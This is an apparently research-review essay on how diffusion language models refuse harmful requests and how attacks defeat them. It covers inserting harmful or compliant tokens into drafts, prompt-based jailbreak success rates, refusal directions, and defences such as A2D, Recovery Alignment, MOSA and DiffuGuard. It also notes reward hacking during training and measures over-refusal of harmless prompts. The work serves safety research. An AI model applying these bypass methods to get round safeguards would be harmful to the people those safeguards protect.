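Tree search and long reasoning both generate text from left to right, so a refusal usually starts at the beginning of the answer. Diffusion language models don't have to follow that order. On existing safety tests, they often look harder to attack than autoregressive models. But the models in these comparisons were also trained differently, so denoising may not explain all of the differences.

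### Refusal in the first few tokens

In 2025, Qi and colleagues showed that safety training in autoregressive models mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, a pattern researchers call shallow alignment. Later in the answer, the tuned model's predictions are much closer to those of the model before safety training.

The tuning objective alone can produce this pattern. Preference tuning raised the earlier model's refusal rate from 20% to 83%. Suppose that all refusals open with "I" and get one score from the reward model, while all compliant answers open with "Sure" and get another. The exact solution to the tuning objective then multiplies the probability of every refusal by one factor and that of every compliant answer by another. This changes the odds between "I" and "Sure", but once the tuned model has written "Sure", it continues exactly as the untuned model would. The KL divergence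 between the two models is 0.93 nats, all of it on the first token.

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) cite evidence that safety in Llama models depends on only about 50 attention heads, and ask whether the training method affects how a network computes refusals. They fine-tuned three base models in three ways: imitating example answers, imitating answers with written reasoning before each decision, and ORPO, a form of preference tuning that, like DPO, trains directly on pairs of answers. In the table, the first number is the percentage of harmful requests, some of them disguised, that got a harmful answer. The second is the percentage of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model refused.

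| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5 / 6.0 | 72.1 / 0.4 | 33.3 / 17.2 |
| Imitation | 34.3 / 59.6 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.4 / 62.4 |
| Imitation with reasoning | 6.7 / 42.8 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 4.3 / 24.0 |
| ORPO | 1.2 / 34.4 | 0.0 / 31.6 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

In Llama and Qwen, the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests peaked in the middle-to-late layers after plain imitation or ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after training with reasoning. The ORPO models learned from a different set of examples, so the method was not the only thing that varied. These measurements compare layers of the network, not positions in the answer, so they don't show that any method spread refusal over more tokens. But the table does show how much training matters, since two autoregressive models with the same base weights can differ by more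 than 30 points in how often they give harmful answers.

Shallow alignment could have quite different effects in a diffusion model, which may fill in the opening late or at the same time as words in the middle. Suppose the first pass fills five positions independently, and each gets a word from a refusal 99% of the time and a word from a harmful answer 1% of the time. If a single refusal word makes the rest of the text a refusal, the model gives a harmful answer only when all five words are harmful, or once in ten billion attempts. If a single harmful word makes the rest of the text harmful, the model fails 4.9% of the time. An autoregressive model whose first word determines whether it refuses would fail 1% of the time.

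Parallel filling can make refusals much more robust or several times weaker, depending on how later passes resolve a draft that mixes refusal and compliance. In LLaDA-1.5, He and colleagues saw refusals replace compliant fragments. But in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, Yamabe and Sakuma (2026) found the opposite weakness serious enough to train models to recover from drafts that already contain affirmative words. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) also warn in *A2D* that harmful text can appear at any position.

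### Separating the decoder from the weights

Testing whether denoising itself affects refusals requires separating the effect of the decoding procedure from that of the weights. Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, studied how refusals develop step by step under both kinds of sampling. They conclude that the sampling strategy plays a central role in safety, distinct from the role of the learned representations. If so, changing the decoder can alter refusals even when the weights stay the same.

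Rahimi and colleagues also track the part of the network's activations related to refusal at each step. In some harmful answers they found what they call incomplete internal recovery, a failure of the activations to return fully to refusal that is not visible in the text. A detector that uses this signal also works on attacks not used in its development, and it adds less than a hundredth of the computation that existing defences add. If activations can reveal failures that the text does not, studies that count refusal phrases in drafts, as some do, may miss part of what happens.

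DiffusionGemma can also generate text token by token with the same weights, which allows an unusually clean separation of the effects of its extra training and its decoder. Comparing the original Gemma 4 with DiffusionGemma in token-by-token mode shows the effect of the training, and comparing DiffusionGemma's two modes shows the effect of the decoder. The scores for these comparisons come from the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, with reasoning switched on.

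| Test | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, token by token | DiffusionGemma, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 43.0 | 33.8 | 28.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 98.7 | 97.2 | 97.4 |

The decoder causes most of the loss in mathematics, while the extra training causes most of the loss in programming and customer service. Neither makes much difference to instruction following, which is mildly encouraging because refusing is probably more like following an instruction than like solving a competition problem. But IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, mostly checks simple requirements such as length and format, and a model could keep those skills while losing some refusals on borderline requests. The same three-way comparison on harmful requests would directly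 measure how the decoder and the extra training each affect refusals.

The number of passes also affects the output. Before reinforcement learning, DiffusionGemma often fell into repetitive loops when limited to 48 passes, but it worked well with more. A safety test of a diffusion model therefore applies to a particular decoder setting as well as particular weights.

### The claim that denoising filters out harmful text

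He et al. argue that denoising itself protects a model. They ran a standard attack designed for autoregressive models on LLaDA-1.5, and it succeeded on 16% of requests. For comparison, they cite a success rate of about 50% on Llama-3-8B from earlier work. They also tried several automated attacks on three diffusion models, and these succeeded less often than on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Their explanation is that each pass reduces the chance of an unsafe answer. Let $D_t$ be the probability that the text is unsafe when $t$ passes remain. They assume that

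$D_{t-1} \le \alpha_t D_t$

where each $\alpha_t$ is below 1. Applying this at every pass gives a final probability of at most the starting one times the product of all the alphas. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends entirely on the assumption and on the size of the alphas. Over 32 passes, an alpha of 0.9 would cut the unsafe probability to 3% of its starting value, while an alpha of 0.99 would leave 72% of it.

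There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that denoising passes by themselves make a model safer. Exact denoising samples from the distribution the network has learned, however many passes it takes. If that distribution gives harmful answers to some prompt 20% of the time, then on average 20% of runs will end in a harmful answer. Individual runs may shift towards or away from refusal along the way, but these shifts average out. The passes can make the model safer only if the sampler departs from exact denoising in a way that makes harmful answers less likely.

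Confidence-based filling is one way this could happen. Suppose a model refuses 60% of the time, always in the same words, and complies 40% of the time in a hundred different ways. The refusal then supplies the most likely word at nearly every position, so a program that always picks the most likely word will nearly always refuse. An autoregressive model with greedy decoding would behave in much the same way, so this advantage is not specific to diffusion. A fair comparison needs both kinds of model to pick words equally greedily.

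#### How the drafts were scored

He and colleagues do show the measured unsafe share falling as denoising proceeds. But they count any sample without a listed refusal phrase as unsafe, so this share can fall even when the model's tendency to refuse stays the same. Suppose a model always refuses, half the time starting "I can't help with" and half the time "Sorry, I can't". At the first pass, the two possible words at each of the first four positions each have a probability of one half. If the program draws these words independently, "I can't" appears in only 44% of the samples. If that were the only listed phrase, the other 56% would count as unsafe, and the figure would drop to zero as the words settled into one of the two sentences.

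This may not explain the whole decline, because the count stayed high for attacks that succeeded. He and colleagues also estimate each alpha as the ratio of two successive measurements and multiply these ratios together. The product is well below 1 for the attacks that mostly failed and close to 1 for those that worked. But the intermediate measurements cancel, leaving the last measurement divided by the first, so the product shows that failed attacks ended with fewer unsafe samples than they started with but doesn't explain why.

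Keywords are also a poor measure of finished answers. Under one automated attack, 66% of LLaDA's answers contained no refusal phrase, but an automated evaluator judged only 18% to be successful attacks. In roughly half of the cases, the model neither refused nor gave the attacker what they wanted. It may have misread the request, answered vaguely or lacked the ability to help. A weak model can look safe for these reasons, which is a problem for the comparison with the more capable GPT-4o. A filter that turned unsafe drafts into refusals would have produced more refusals than LLaDA gave.

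#### What forced left-to-right decoding can show

He and colleagues obtained the 16% figure by making LLaDA-1.5 fill its answer strictly from left to right, to match autoregressive generation. They used 32 passes for answers of up to 128 tokens, or four tokens per pass on average. If accepted tokens stay in place, as they do in plain masked denoising, the opening is final after the first pass or so, and the model has little more chance to replace "Sure" than an autoregressive model has. The low success rate is therefore weak evidence that later passes correct bad openings.

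Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, ran the same attack on LLaDA-1.5 with its default decoding. The model refused 97% of requests under the attack and 98% of the same requests without it. At first sight, free filling order seems safer, with a failure rate of 3% compared with 16% for forced left-to-right order. That would be consistent with Rahimi and colleagues' view that sampling is important.

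The two teams' results for plain requests make this comparison unreliable. Both teams used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public set. With no attack, He and colleagues found no refusal phrase in 19% of LLaDA-1.5's answers, and their evaluator judged 10% of the answers to be failures. Shnaidman and colleagues found no refusal phrase in 2%, and their safety classifier judged none of the answers harmful. The 17-point gap in answers without a refusal phrase is larger than the gap between the two attack results, even though the model and requests were the same. The number of passes, the length of the answers and the lists of phrases could all contribute to this difference.

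Within each team's own results, the attack barely worked, raising the failure rate by one point in the steering study and by at most six in the study by He and colleagues. This suggests that the attack suits LLaDA poorly, whatever order the program fills the text in. Shnaidman and colleagues similarly conclude that methods designed around next-token prediction transfer badly to diffusion. An attack designed for one kind of model is a poor test of whether another kind would resist an attack designed for it. Similarly, Go programs that beat every known opponent still lost to a newly trained one.

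#### Differences in training

LLaDA-1.5 and Llama-3-8B come from different developers, who used different data and safety training. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment shows that, within a single autoregressive design, safety training alone can produce a gap as large as the one between 16% and 50%.

Safety also varies widely among diffusion models. On plain requests from JailbreakBench, He and colleagues' evaluator marked 15% of LLaDA's answers as failures, 10% of LLaDA-1.5's, and none from Dream, another open diffusion model. In the steering study, the diffusion model MMaDA-8B-MixCoT refused only 26% of such requests, and the classifier rated only half of its answers safe. If denoising strongly filtered out harmful text regardless of training, MMaDA should have done much better.

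In the steering study, Shnaidman and colleagues also altered LLaDA's activations during only some passes to test when refusals form. Changes in the earliest passes had a large effect on refusal, mostly from the first pass, while changes in the last passes had little effect. LLaDA writes long answers in blocks, and altering only the first block worked about as well as altering all of them. These results seem closer to a diffusion version of shallow alignment, with refusal concentrated in the first few passes instead of the first few tokens. They are hard to reconcile with a filter that gradually corrects early disturbances.

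He and colleagues also found that some kinds of harmful request defeat the effect. These requests succeeded in most attempts on the LLaDA models and in 5 of 10 attempts on Google's Gemini Diffusion.

These attacks work poorly on LLaDA and Dream, and repeating the tests may well give the same low success rates. But the tests don't establish that repeated denoising is why the rates are low.

### Models converted from autoregressive weights

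LLaDA was not converted from an autoregressive model, so its refusals come from its own training. Dream and Fast-dLLM started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model from Alibaba, so researchers can use them to test how converting a model to diffusion affects its refusals.

Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Retrain—Align*, describe the usual steps:

1. Copy the weights of the autoregressive model into a network with the same layers.
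2. Let each position use the text on both sides of it, instead of only the text before it.
3. Mask a random share of the tokens in each training text, and train the network to restore them.

In an autoregressive network, the output at each position predicts the next token. The converted model retains this offset, which keeps the knowledge from its earlier training usable. The program therefore reads the prediction for a masked position from the output one position to its left.

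Peng and colleagues suspect that the hard part of language modelling is learning good internal representations, and that these can serve any writing order. Their own method adds a penalty that keeps the new network's activations close to those of the original, at every layer and every token. The total loss is

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{denoise}} + \lambda\,(1 - \cos)$

where the cosine, averaged over layers and positions, measures how closely the two sets of activations point the same way, and lambda is normally 10. The original network reads the complete text while the new one reads the masked text. With this penalty, a converted model of 1.7 billion parameters solved 40.5% of a set of programming problems within ten attempts, against 31.1% without it.

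That is evidence about programming, but the method might also help to preserve refusals. Peng and colleagues found that they could freeze the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one position at a time, without lowering quality. If refusal depends on neurons in those blocks, freezing them would at least keep their weights intact. The penalty alone gives a weaker guarantee, because refusal may account for only a small part of the activations. If a component makes up a tenth of an activation's length, deleting it entirely still leaves a cosine of 0.995 with the original. The penalty would rise by just 0.05, and nothing else in training on code would push the network to restore the missing part.

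Some of the mechanism behind refusal carries over to existing diffusion models. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (Dumitrescu, Lek et al., 2026) found that the neurons involved in refusal in Qwen2.5 keep that role in Dream and Fast-dLLM.

Without interference, harmful requests succeeded 1.9% of the time on Dream and 7.0% of the time on Fast-dLLM in these tests, so both converted models usually refuse. Measuring how much refusal the conversion preserved would require the rate for the exact Qwen2.5 weights that each model started from, on the same requests and with the same judge. It would also require knowing how much refusal came from later training, since Dream's developers tuned the tested version to follow instructions. Much of Dream's refusal could have come from that tuning even if the neurons survived from Qwen2.5.

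The function of these neurons is also uncertain. Dumitrescu and colleagues identify them by comparing activations on harmful and harmless prompts, so some may detect a dangerous topic instead of producing a refusal. The same doubt applied to the probe that Yin and colleagues used on reasoning models. Tests show that the neurons' contribution changes the answers, so they matter for refusal, but a refusal could depend on detecting the topic first. In most of their models, Nguyen and colleagues saw early-layer effects suggesting that networks learn about harm during pretraining, before any safety training. A converted model might therefore inherit the ability to recognize a harmful request even if it had to relearn how to respond.

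### Refusal directions in diffusion models

The steering study seems to support the opposite conclusion. A network represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called a vector. Researchers average these vectors over many harmful requests and again over many harmless ones, and the difference between the two averages is called a refusal direction. Earlier work had shown that a single such direction largely controls refusal in autoregressive models. Shnaidman and colleagues found the same in LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5.

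Some of the findings are specific to diffusion. In an autoregressive model, each token can draw only on the text before it, so a marker placed before the user's request carries no information about the request. In LLaDA, information flows both ways, and a refusal direction taken from the markers before the request was almost as effective as one taken from the markers after it. A direction found with English requests also affected refusals in Chinese, and vice versa, so it probably reflects the meaning of a request more than its wording.

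Shnaidman and colleagues applied LLaDA's refusal direction to the autoregressive Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found no measurable effect on refusals. They conclude that representations of safety depend on the architecture. However, Dumitrescu and colleagues found that refusal neurons still functioned after a model was converted from autoregressive to diffusion, which suggests that architecture is not the only factor.

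The two results are compatible because the models in each pair are related differently. Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights, so each neuron in Dream has a counterpart in Qwen2.5. LLaDA and Llama-3 have broadly similar designs, but their developers trained them separately from random starting points, so the 500th number in one network need not mean the same thing as the 500th number in the other. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a common size for models of this scale, typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so a change along one barely affects the other. We would therefore expect the transfer to fail even if both models computed refusals in exactly the same way.

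The comparison needs a control, a second pair of models that share an architecture but were trained separately. If LLaDA's direction also failed on an unrelated diffusion model, the difference in architecture would not explain the failure. A better test would apply a refusal direction from Qwen2.5 to Dream. Dream was initialized from Qwen2.5's weights, so the two models start with the same coordinates, and failure would be evidence that conversion changes how a network represents refusal. Success would extend the finding about individual neurons to the overall pattern of activations.

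The results on shared weights are more relevant to a developer converting a safety-trained model. They give some reason to expect that the parts of the network responsible for refusal will survive the conversion, along with any weaknesses in them. But the model can refuse less often even if a neuron keeps its role, because refusal also depends on how strongly the neuron responds and how the new decoder uses the resulting probabilities.

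## Trials of safety training designed for diffusion language models

Ordinary refusal training gives a diffusion model no loss term for a draft that already contains part of a harmful answer. Several teams have tried to address this, some with further training and others by changing the decoding procedure. Their comparisons also provide direct evidence on whether existing training methods work on diffusion models, because they apply refusal training, DPO and reward-based training to the same models.

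### Drafts that refusal training never covers

Jeung and colleagues measured how much safety tuning changes a model's predictions as an answer is filled in. They used LLaDA's untuned base model to write harmful answers to 150 harmful requests, then rebuilt each answer one token at a time. At each step they computed the KL divergence between the tuned model's prediction and the base model's. It was large for the first few tokens and then fell quickly, whether they filled the answer from left to right, at random or in order of confidence. The tuned model therefore differs from the base model mainly when the answer is nearly empty, much as refusal in autoregressive models is concentrated in the first few tokens.

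Yamabe and Sakuma put randomly chosen tokens from a harmful answer into LLaDA's draft and let the model finish the text. From an empty draft, the model gave harmful answers to 2% of requests. The rate was 17% with one token out of 128 taken from the harmful answer, 44% with four, and 89% with sixteen.

Anyone who runs open weights or uses an interface that accepts partly written text can edit the model's draft, but a person typing into a chat window can't. Yamabe and Sakuma also found that attackers who control only the prompt can exploit the same weakness, with a success rate of 58% on LLaDA.

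Reward-based training doesn't fix this automatically. A model that refuses when it starts from an empty draft almost never produces a contaminated draft, so it gets almost no training signal about how to handle one.

### Training on contaminated drafts

Two of the methods put the missing drafts into the training data. A2D, the method of Jeung and colleagues, needs only a small change to the usual denoising loss:

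1. Take a request and an answer from a set of 30,000 examples, some harmful and some safe.
2. Pick a masking rate at random between almost 0 and 1, and mask about that share of the answer.
3. If the answer is safe, train the model to restore the masked words. If it is harmful, train the model to predict an end-of-text token at every masked position.

For a harmful answer $y$ with masked positions $M$, the loss is

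$-\sum_{i \in M} \log q(\text{end} \mid x, y_{\text{visible}})$

where $q$ is the model's prediction for position $i$. This is the term that refusal training lacks. Because the masking rate varies over the whole range, the model sees harmful drafts at every stage, from nearly empty to nearly complete. Safe examples include refusals of harmful requests, so the model still learns to refuse in words.

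Jeung and colleagues chose the end-of-text token because diffusion models already use it heavily as padding. Training the models in the same way with a common word, a rare word or an unused symbol gave nearly as much protection, but scores on the knowledge test MMLU were 3 to 8 points lower than with the end-of-text token.

Recovery Alignment, from Yamabe and Sakuma, asks the model to write its way back to a safe answer:

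1. Take a harmful request and a harmful answer, keep a few of the answer's tokens and mask the rest.
2. Have the model denoise from there to a finished text.
3. Score the text with a reward model that rates safety and usefulness, and update the model with GRPO.
4. Raise the number of kept tokens steadily over the 2,500 training steps.

The gradual increase matters, because the model failed to learn when Yamabe and Sakuma used the largest number of tokens from the start. Setting the maximum too high led to reward hacking, with the model giving meaningless answers.

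The table shows the percentage of requests for which LLaDA gave a harmful answer, by the number of harmful tokens already in its 128-token draft.

| Training added | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 17.3 | 44.0 | 88.7 | 96.7 |
| DPO | 4.3 | 10.0 | 26.0 | 81.7 | 95.3 |
| Reward training, empty drafts only | 1.7 | 7.3 | 22.0 | 76.7 | 92.3 |
| Recovery Alignment | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 50.7 |

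The last two rows are the best-controlled comparison in this literature. Both use the same reward model, dataset and algorithm, and they differ only in the drafts from which training starts. With 16 harmful tokens in place, changing the starting drafts cuts the failure rate from 77% to 8%.

Recovery Alignment also helped against attacks that reword or disguise a request without altering the draft. On LLaDA, the success rates of three such attacks fell from 44% to 10%, 93% to 72%, and 81% to 45%. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that a harmful answer must eventually put harmful words into the draft, however the prompt is worded, which gives a model trained to recover another chance to detect the harm. If so, the method should help least when the answer doesn't look harmful on the surface, which is how they explain the 72%.

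With 32 harmful tokens in the draft, the model trained with Recovery Alignment still fails half the time. It has to write coherent, safe text around words it can't remove, which may be close to impossible when they make up a quarter of the answer, whereas a model trained with A2D only has to stop. Against one attack that fills in much of the draft, A2D cut LLaDA's failure rate from 83% to 1%, while Recovery Alignment cut it from 92% to 36%. The two teams used different requests, so the comparison is rough. A2D's near-zero figure is also partly due to testing on drafts very similar to its training data. Two rewording attacks, which are nothing like that data, still succeeded 12% and 17% of the time.

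#### The cost in ability and over-refusal

Jeung and colleagues compared A2D with other training methods on the same three models. In the table, the first number is the average attack success rate over direct requests and four kinds of attack. The second is the percentage of 70 long, harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that the model answered. VRPO is a method related to DPO and made for diffusion models.

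| Training added | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 / 55.7 | 58.4 / 45.7 | 40.2 / 14.3 |
| Refusal training | 51.5 / 25.7 | 49.6 / 28.6 | 36.4 / 4.3 |
| VRPO | 21.6 / 44.3 | 48.6 / 20.0 | 22.7 / 12.9 |
| A2D | 6.8 / 47.1 | 9.1 / 54.3 | 2.8 / 12.9 |

Plain refusal training removes less than a sixth of the successful attacks and makes the models refuse many more harmless requests. A2D has much smaller side effects. After A2D training, LLaDA answered 33 harmless prompts, down from 39, while LLaDA-1.5 answered six more than before. The A2D-trained models refused nothing in XSTest, an easier set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Their mathematics scores fell by one or two points, and their programming scores held steady or rose.

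A fourth kind of training made the models less safe. Fine-tuning only on the safe answers in the dataset raised the failure rate on direct harmful requests from 15% to 44% on LLaDA, and from 0.2% to 32% on Dream. This bears on weight conversion, because DiffusionGemma's makers taught Gemma 4's weights to denoise using ordinary examples. (The effect may be smaller there, since many of the prompts in this dataset are themselves about sensitive subjects, and answering them teaches a model not to refuse.)

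Recovery Alignment barely changed LLaDA's average over eleven ability tests, which was 52.6% compared with 52.2% before. But truthfulness rose by about six points, and the score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, fell from 22.0% to 17.1%, or eight fewer problems solved. None of the eleven tests measures refusals of harmless requests, which is a serious omission because the method trains only on harmful ones.

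A2D also gives evidence on how decoder changes affect safety. Jeung and colleagues ran the trained LLaDA with five filling orders, and one rewording attack succeeded between 9% and 23% of the time, most often when the model filled from left to right. Before any extra training, the same attack almost never succeeded on Dream when it filled from right to left, but only because Dream mostly wrote end-of-text tokens, so the low success rate is not evidence that this order made the model safer.

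### Middle positions and early passes

Other teams traced the weakness to more specific places, which at first seem to differ. In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2026) put short compliant phrases at different positions in LLaDA's draft. The further into the answer the phrase was, the more often the final text was harmful. When the phrase came at the start, the model often went back to refusing. When it came in the middle, the model might open with a refusal and then abandon it to fit the phrase.

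Attackers who control only the prompt have trouble exploiting this. Attempts to force chosen words into the answer worked 33% of the time at the start of the answer and 2% of the time in the middle. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the order in which LLaDA fills in its answer, which in practice is roughly left to right for both harmful and harmless prompts. They conclude that defenders have the advantage in the middle of the answer.

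Their method, MOSA, uses reinforcement learning to put a refusal there. For a safe sentence $s^+$ and a harmful one $s^-$, the reward is

$\max_k \log p(s^+ \text{ at } k) - \max_k \log p(s^- \text{ at } k)$

where $k$ runs over the possible starting positions between the 20th and 60th tokens. A KL penalty keeps the model close to the original. Each safe sentence finishes with an end token, so that even if the opening complies, the answer soon stops. Training on 3,000 harmful questions took 12 minutes on two GPUs.

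Xie and colleagues tested MOSA on LLaDA against eight prompt-based attacks. On requests from the public AdvBench set, the attacks succeeded on average 73% of the time against the original model and 7% against MOSA. When the same training targeted the opening words, they succeeded 30% of the time, so position made a large difference. Part of the gain comes from answers that begin to comply and then run into a refusal, which tends to make them too muddled to be useful. MOSA lowered scores in mathematics and programming by one or two points. As with Recovery Alignment, the ability tests don't cover harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse.

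MOSA did less well when Yamabe and Sakuma trained LLaDA with it themselves. Three rewording attacks still succeeded 27%, 78% and 66% of the time. With 16 harmful tokens in the draft, the failure rate was 80%, hardly better than the original model's 89%. Like ordinary tuning, MOSA trains from a fully masked draft, so training never starts from a draft that already contains harmful tokens. Rewarding different token positions doesn't fix this.

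Li, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuGuard*, emphasize early passes instead. They forced a refusal word into the first position of LLaDA's answer at different stages of a 64-pass run. Earlier insertions helped more, and an early one cut attack success by about 23 points more than one midway through.

These diagnoses are compatible, because one concerns where a token is in the response and the other concerns when it appears. Xie and colleagues varied the phrase's position but always inserted it before the first pass, while Li and colleagues varied the timing but always used the first position. Early tokens matter most because a token constrains everything the model fills in later. A token in the middle constrains the text on both sides, since the model has to write something that leads up to it. Later insertions did more damage in Yamabe and Sakuma's experiments, but they also involved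 more tokens, which could explain the apparent conflict.

Xie and colleagues saw LLaDA recover from compliant openings, but Li and colleagues found that one compliant word at the start raised attack success on the same model by 77 points. Differences in answer length or in the automatic judge might explain the disagreement. Either way, the disagreement is a reason to defend the opening.

### Defences that change only the decoder

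If the sampling strategy affects safety, as Rahimi and colleagues concluded, a developer might be able to make a diffusion model safer without training it further. Li and colleagues blame unsafe answers on the usual rule of keeping the tokens with the highest confidence scores. When a harmful request is disguised, LLaDA's deeper layers can favor refusal words at some positions and compliant words at others. If the compliant words have slightly higher scores, the program keeps them and masks the refusal words again.

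Keeping tokens at random instead does reduce attack success, but only a little. On one set of disguised requests it fell from 24% to 21%, while accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75% to 64%. DiffuGuard therefore uses randomness mainly at the beginning, and adds a repair stage:

1. At pass $n$ of $N$, rank each token by $(1-\alpha_n)$ times its confidence plus $\alpha_n$ times a random number, where $\alpha_n$ falls steadily to zero by the last pass.
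2. Compare the model's internal activations on the full prompt with those on the bare request inside it. A large difference suggests that the surrounding text has distorted the model's response.
3. If the difference is too large, mask part of the first finished block again, forbid the tokens that were there, and regenerate them.

The second step requires the program to separate a request from the text an attacker has wrapped around it, which may be hard outside a test.

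Li and colleagues report that DiffuGuard, combined with a safety instruction in the prompt, cut average attack success from 47.9% to 14.7% over six sets of attacks and four models. DiffuGuard alone cut it to 27.8%, and the instruction alone to about 33%. Most of DiffuGuard's own reduction came from attacks that write into the draft, where the repair stage accounts for nearly all of the effect. For three sets of attacks that work through the prompt, LLaDA's failure rates fell only from 24% to 21%, from 27% to 23%, and from 39% to 32%. GSM8K accuracy dropped by three points on LLaDA and one on Dream.

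Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, retested DiffuGuard with three kinds of attack and got very different results from Li and colleagues. On JailbreakBench requests, DiffuGuard lowered the average attack success rate from 41% to 34% on LLaDA but raised it from 19% to 42% on Dream, where Li and colleagues had seen one of their largest improvements. Lee and colleagues were proposing a rival method and may not have tuned DiffuGuard as carefully as their own. But the plain safety instruction also had opposite effects in the two studies, raising LLaDA's average from 41% to 51% in the retest after lowering it from 47% to 30% in Li and colleagues' tests. Results for decoding defences seem to depend heavily on the attacks and settings, so a developer would need to repeat the tests on the exact system in use.

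The defence from Lee and colleagues changes the activations as well as the masks. They compute one direction that separates harmful from harmless requests and another that separates refusals from compliant answers. On each pass, the program uses the first direction to measure how risky the draft looks. Above a threshold, it pushes the activations at masked positions towards refusal, more strongly as the risk rises. After the first block of 32 tokens, a small classifier checks the result. If the block looks unsafe, the program masks it again, along with 80% of the user's prompt, and regenerates the block.

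This cut average attack success on JailbreakBench requests from 41% to 23% on LLaDA. The improvement on Dream was one to three points. An attack that writes into the draft still succeeded 63% of the time on LLaDA, down from 86%. Refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose slightly on the LLaDA models and fell from 33% to 24% on Dream. Most of the loss in ability was in LLaDA's GSM8K scores.

In a test on Dream, masking 60% of the prompt left attack success at 78%. Masking all of it lowered the rate to 27%, but this removes the entire request from the model's input. If the classifier flags the answer to a harmless request, the user may get a fluent reply unrelated to what they asked, and a count of refusals wouldn't include that failure.

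Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, take a more mathematical route, a form of guidance. If $D$ is the model's prediction of the clean text and $D_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the prediction one would make from unsafe texts alone, then the prediction from safe texts alone is

$D_{\text{safe}} = D + w\,(D - D_{\text{unsafe}})$

where the weight $w$ is the odds that the current draft came from an unsafe text. They estimate $D_{\text{unsafe}}$ from a stock of known unsafe texts, and find that 500 to 1,000 are enough to get most of the benefit. The formula is exact for an ideal model. In practice nobody can compute $w$, so they replace it with an estimate multiplied by a constant chosen by hand, and the guarantee no longer strictly holds. The exact formula also ignores any unsafe text that differs from the draft in even one filled position, so they use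 a looser measure of similarity. They report far fewer unsafe outputs with little loss of fluency. A harmful answer unlike anything in the stock remains the obvious difficulty.

### Preference tuning with estimated likelihoods

For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the DPO loss is

$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y^+) - \Delta(y^-)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$

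A diffusion model can only estimate these log probabilities, because it can reach the same text by a huge number of denoising paths, and nobody can add them all up. Developers use a lower bound instead, as they also do when tuning image models:

$\log \pi(y \mid x) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i \in M} \log q(y_i \mid x, y_{\text{visible}})\right]$

Here $\lambda$ is a masking rate drawn at random between 0 and 1, and $M$ is the set of positions masked at that rate. The formula measures how well the model restores the masked part of the answer, scales up the result, and averages over many maskings.

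This causes two problems. The difference between two lower bounds isn't a bound on the true difference, so a pair can look more or less separated than it is. The estimates are also very noisy. If the answer has 100 tokens and $\lambda$ happens to be 0.02, the estimate rests on about two tokens, each weighted by 50.

Noise slows training and, because the loss is curved, also biases the loss estimate. Suppose the true value inside the $\sigma$ is 2, which means the model already separates the pair well and the loss is 0.13. If noise adds or subtracts 4 with equal probability, the average loss rises to 1.06 and the average gradient is almost four times too strong, so training keeps adjusting the model on a pair it has already learned.

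LLaDA-1.5 is a version of LLaDA tuned with variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO). To reduce the noise, VRPO draws more maskings for each answer, gives each masking its own rate instead of drawing several at the same rate, and uses the same maskings for the tuned model and the reference model. Sharing the maskings makes much of the error cancel when the loss subtracts one model's estimate from the other's. For example, if the two errors have the same variance and a correlation of 0.9, sharing cuts the variance of their difference by 90%.

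Less noise alone didn't make the model much safer. In Jeung and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded on average 60% of the time on LLaDA and 58% on LLaDA-1.5. Li and colleagues measured 47% on both. Preference data about safety makes more difference. When Jeung and colleagues applied VRPO with such data, the average fell from 60% to 22% on LLaDA and from 40% to 23% on Dream. On LLaDA-1.5 it fell only to 49%, and the model answered less than half as many of the long harmless prompts as before.

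Training that doesn't compare pairs of answers may work better for plain requests. In Yamabe and Sakuma's tests, MMaDA, whose safety training is weak, gave harmful answers to 80% of plain harmful requests. DPO reduced this to 39%, and reward-based training from empty drafts reduced it to 2%. The two methods learn from different signals, so noisy likelihoods may not fully explain the difference. But the result shows that a standard training method can teach a diffusion model to refuse direct requests.

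Unlike refusal training, preference tuning also covers contaminated drafts to some extent. To estimate the bound for a rejected harmful answer, part of the answer is masked and the model has to predict the masked words. The loss makes the model worse at this. The model learns which words to avoid in a half-written harmful answer but not what to write instead, whereas A2D gives it a specific target. That may be why VRPO's results fall between those of refusal training and A2D on all three models. Against an attack that fills in much of the draft, VRPO with safety data still failed 45% of the time on LLaDA, 73% on LLaDA-1.5 and 68% on Dream.

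## Experiments on minimizing learned energies

In the trials with diffusion models, the most effective training started from partly finished drafts that a decoder might have to correct. Models that minimize an energy need similar training because their optimizer moves a candidate towards whatever the network rates best. This can take the candidate far from anything in the training data, where the network's ratings are reliable only if training corrected them.

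### One computation with two purposes

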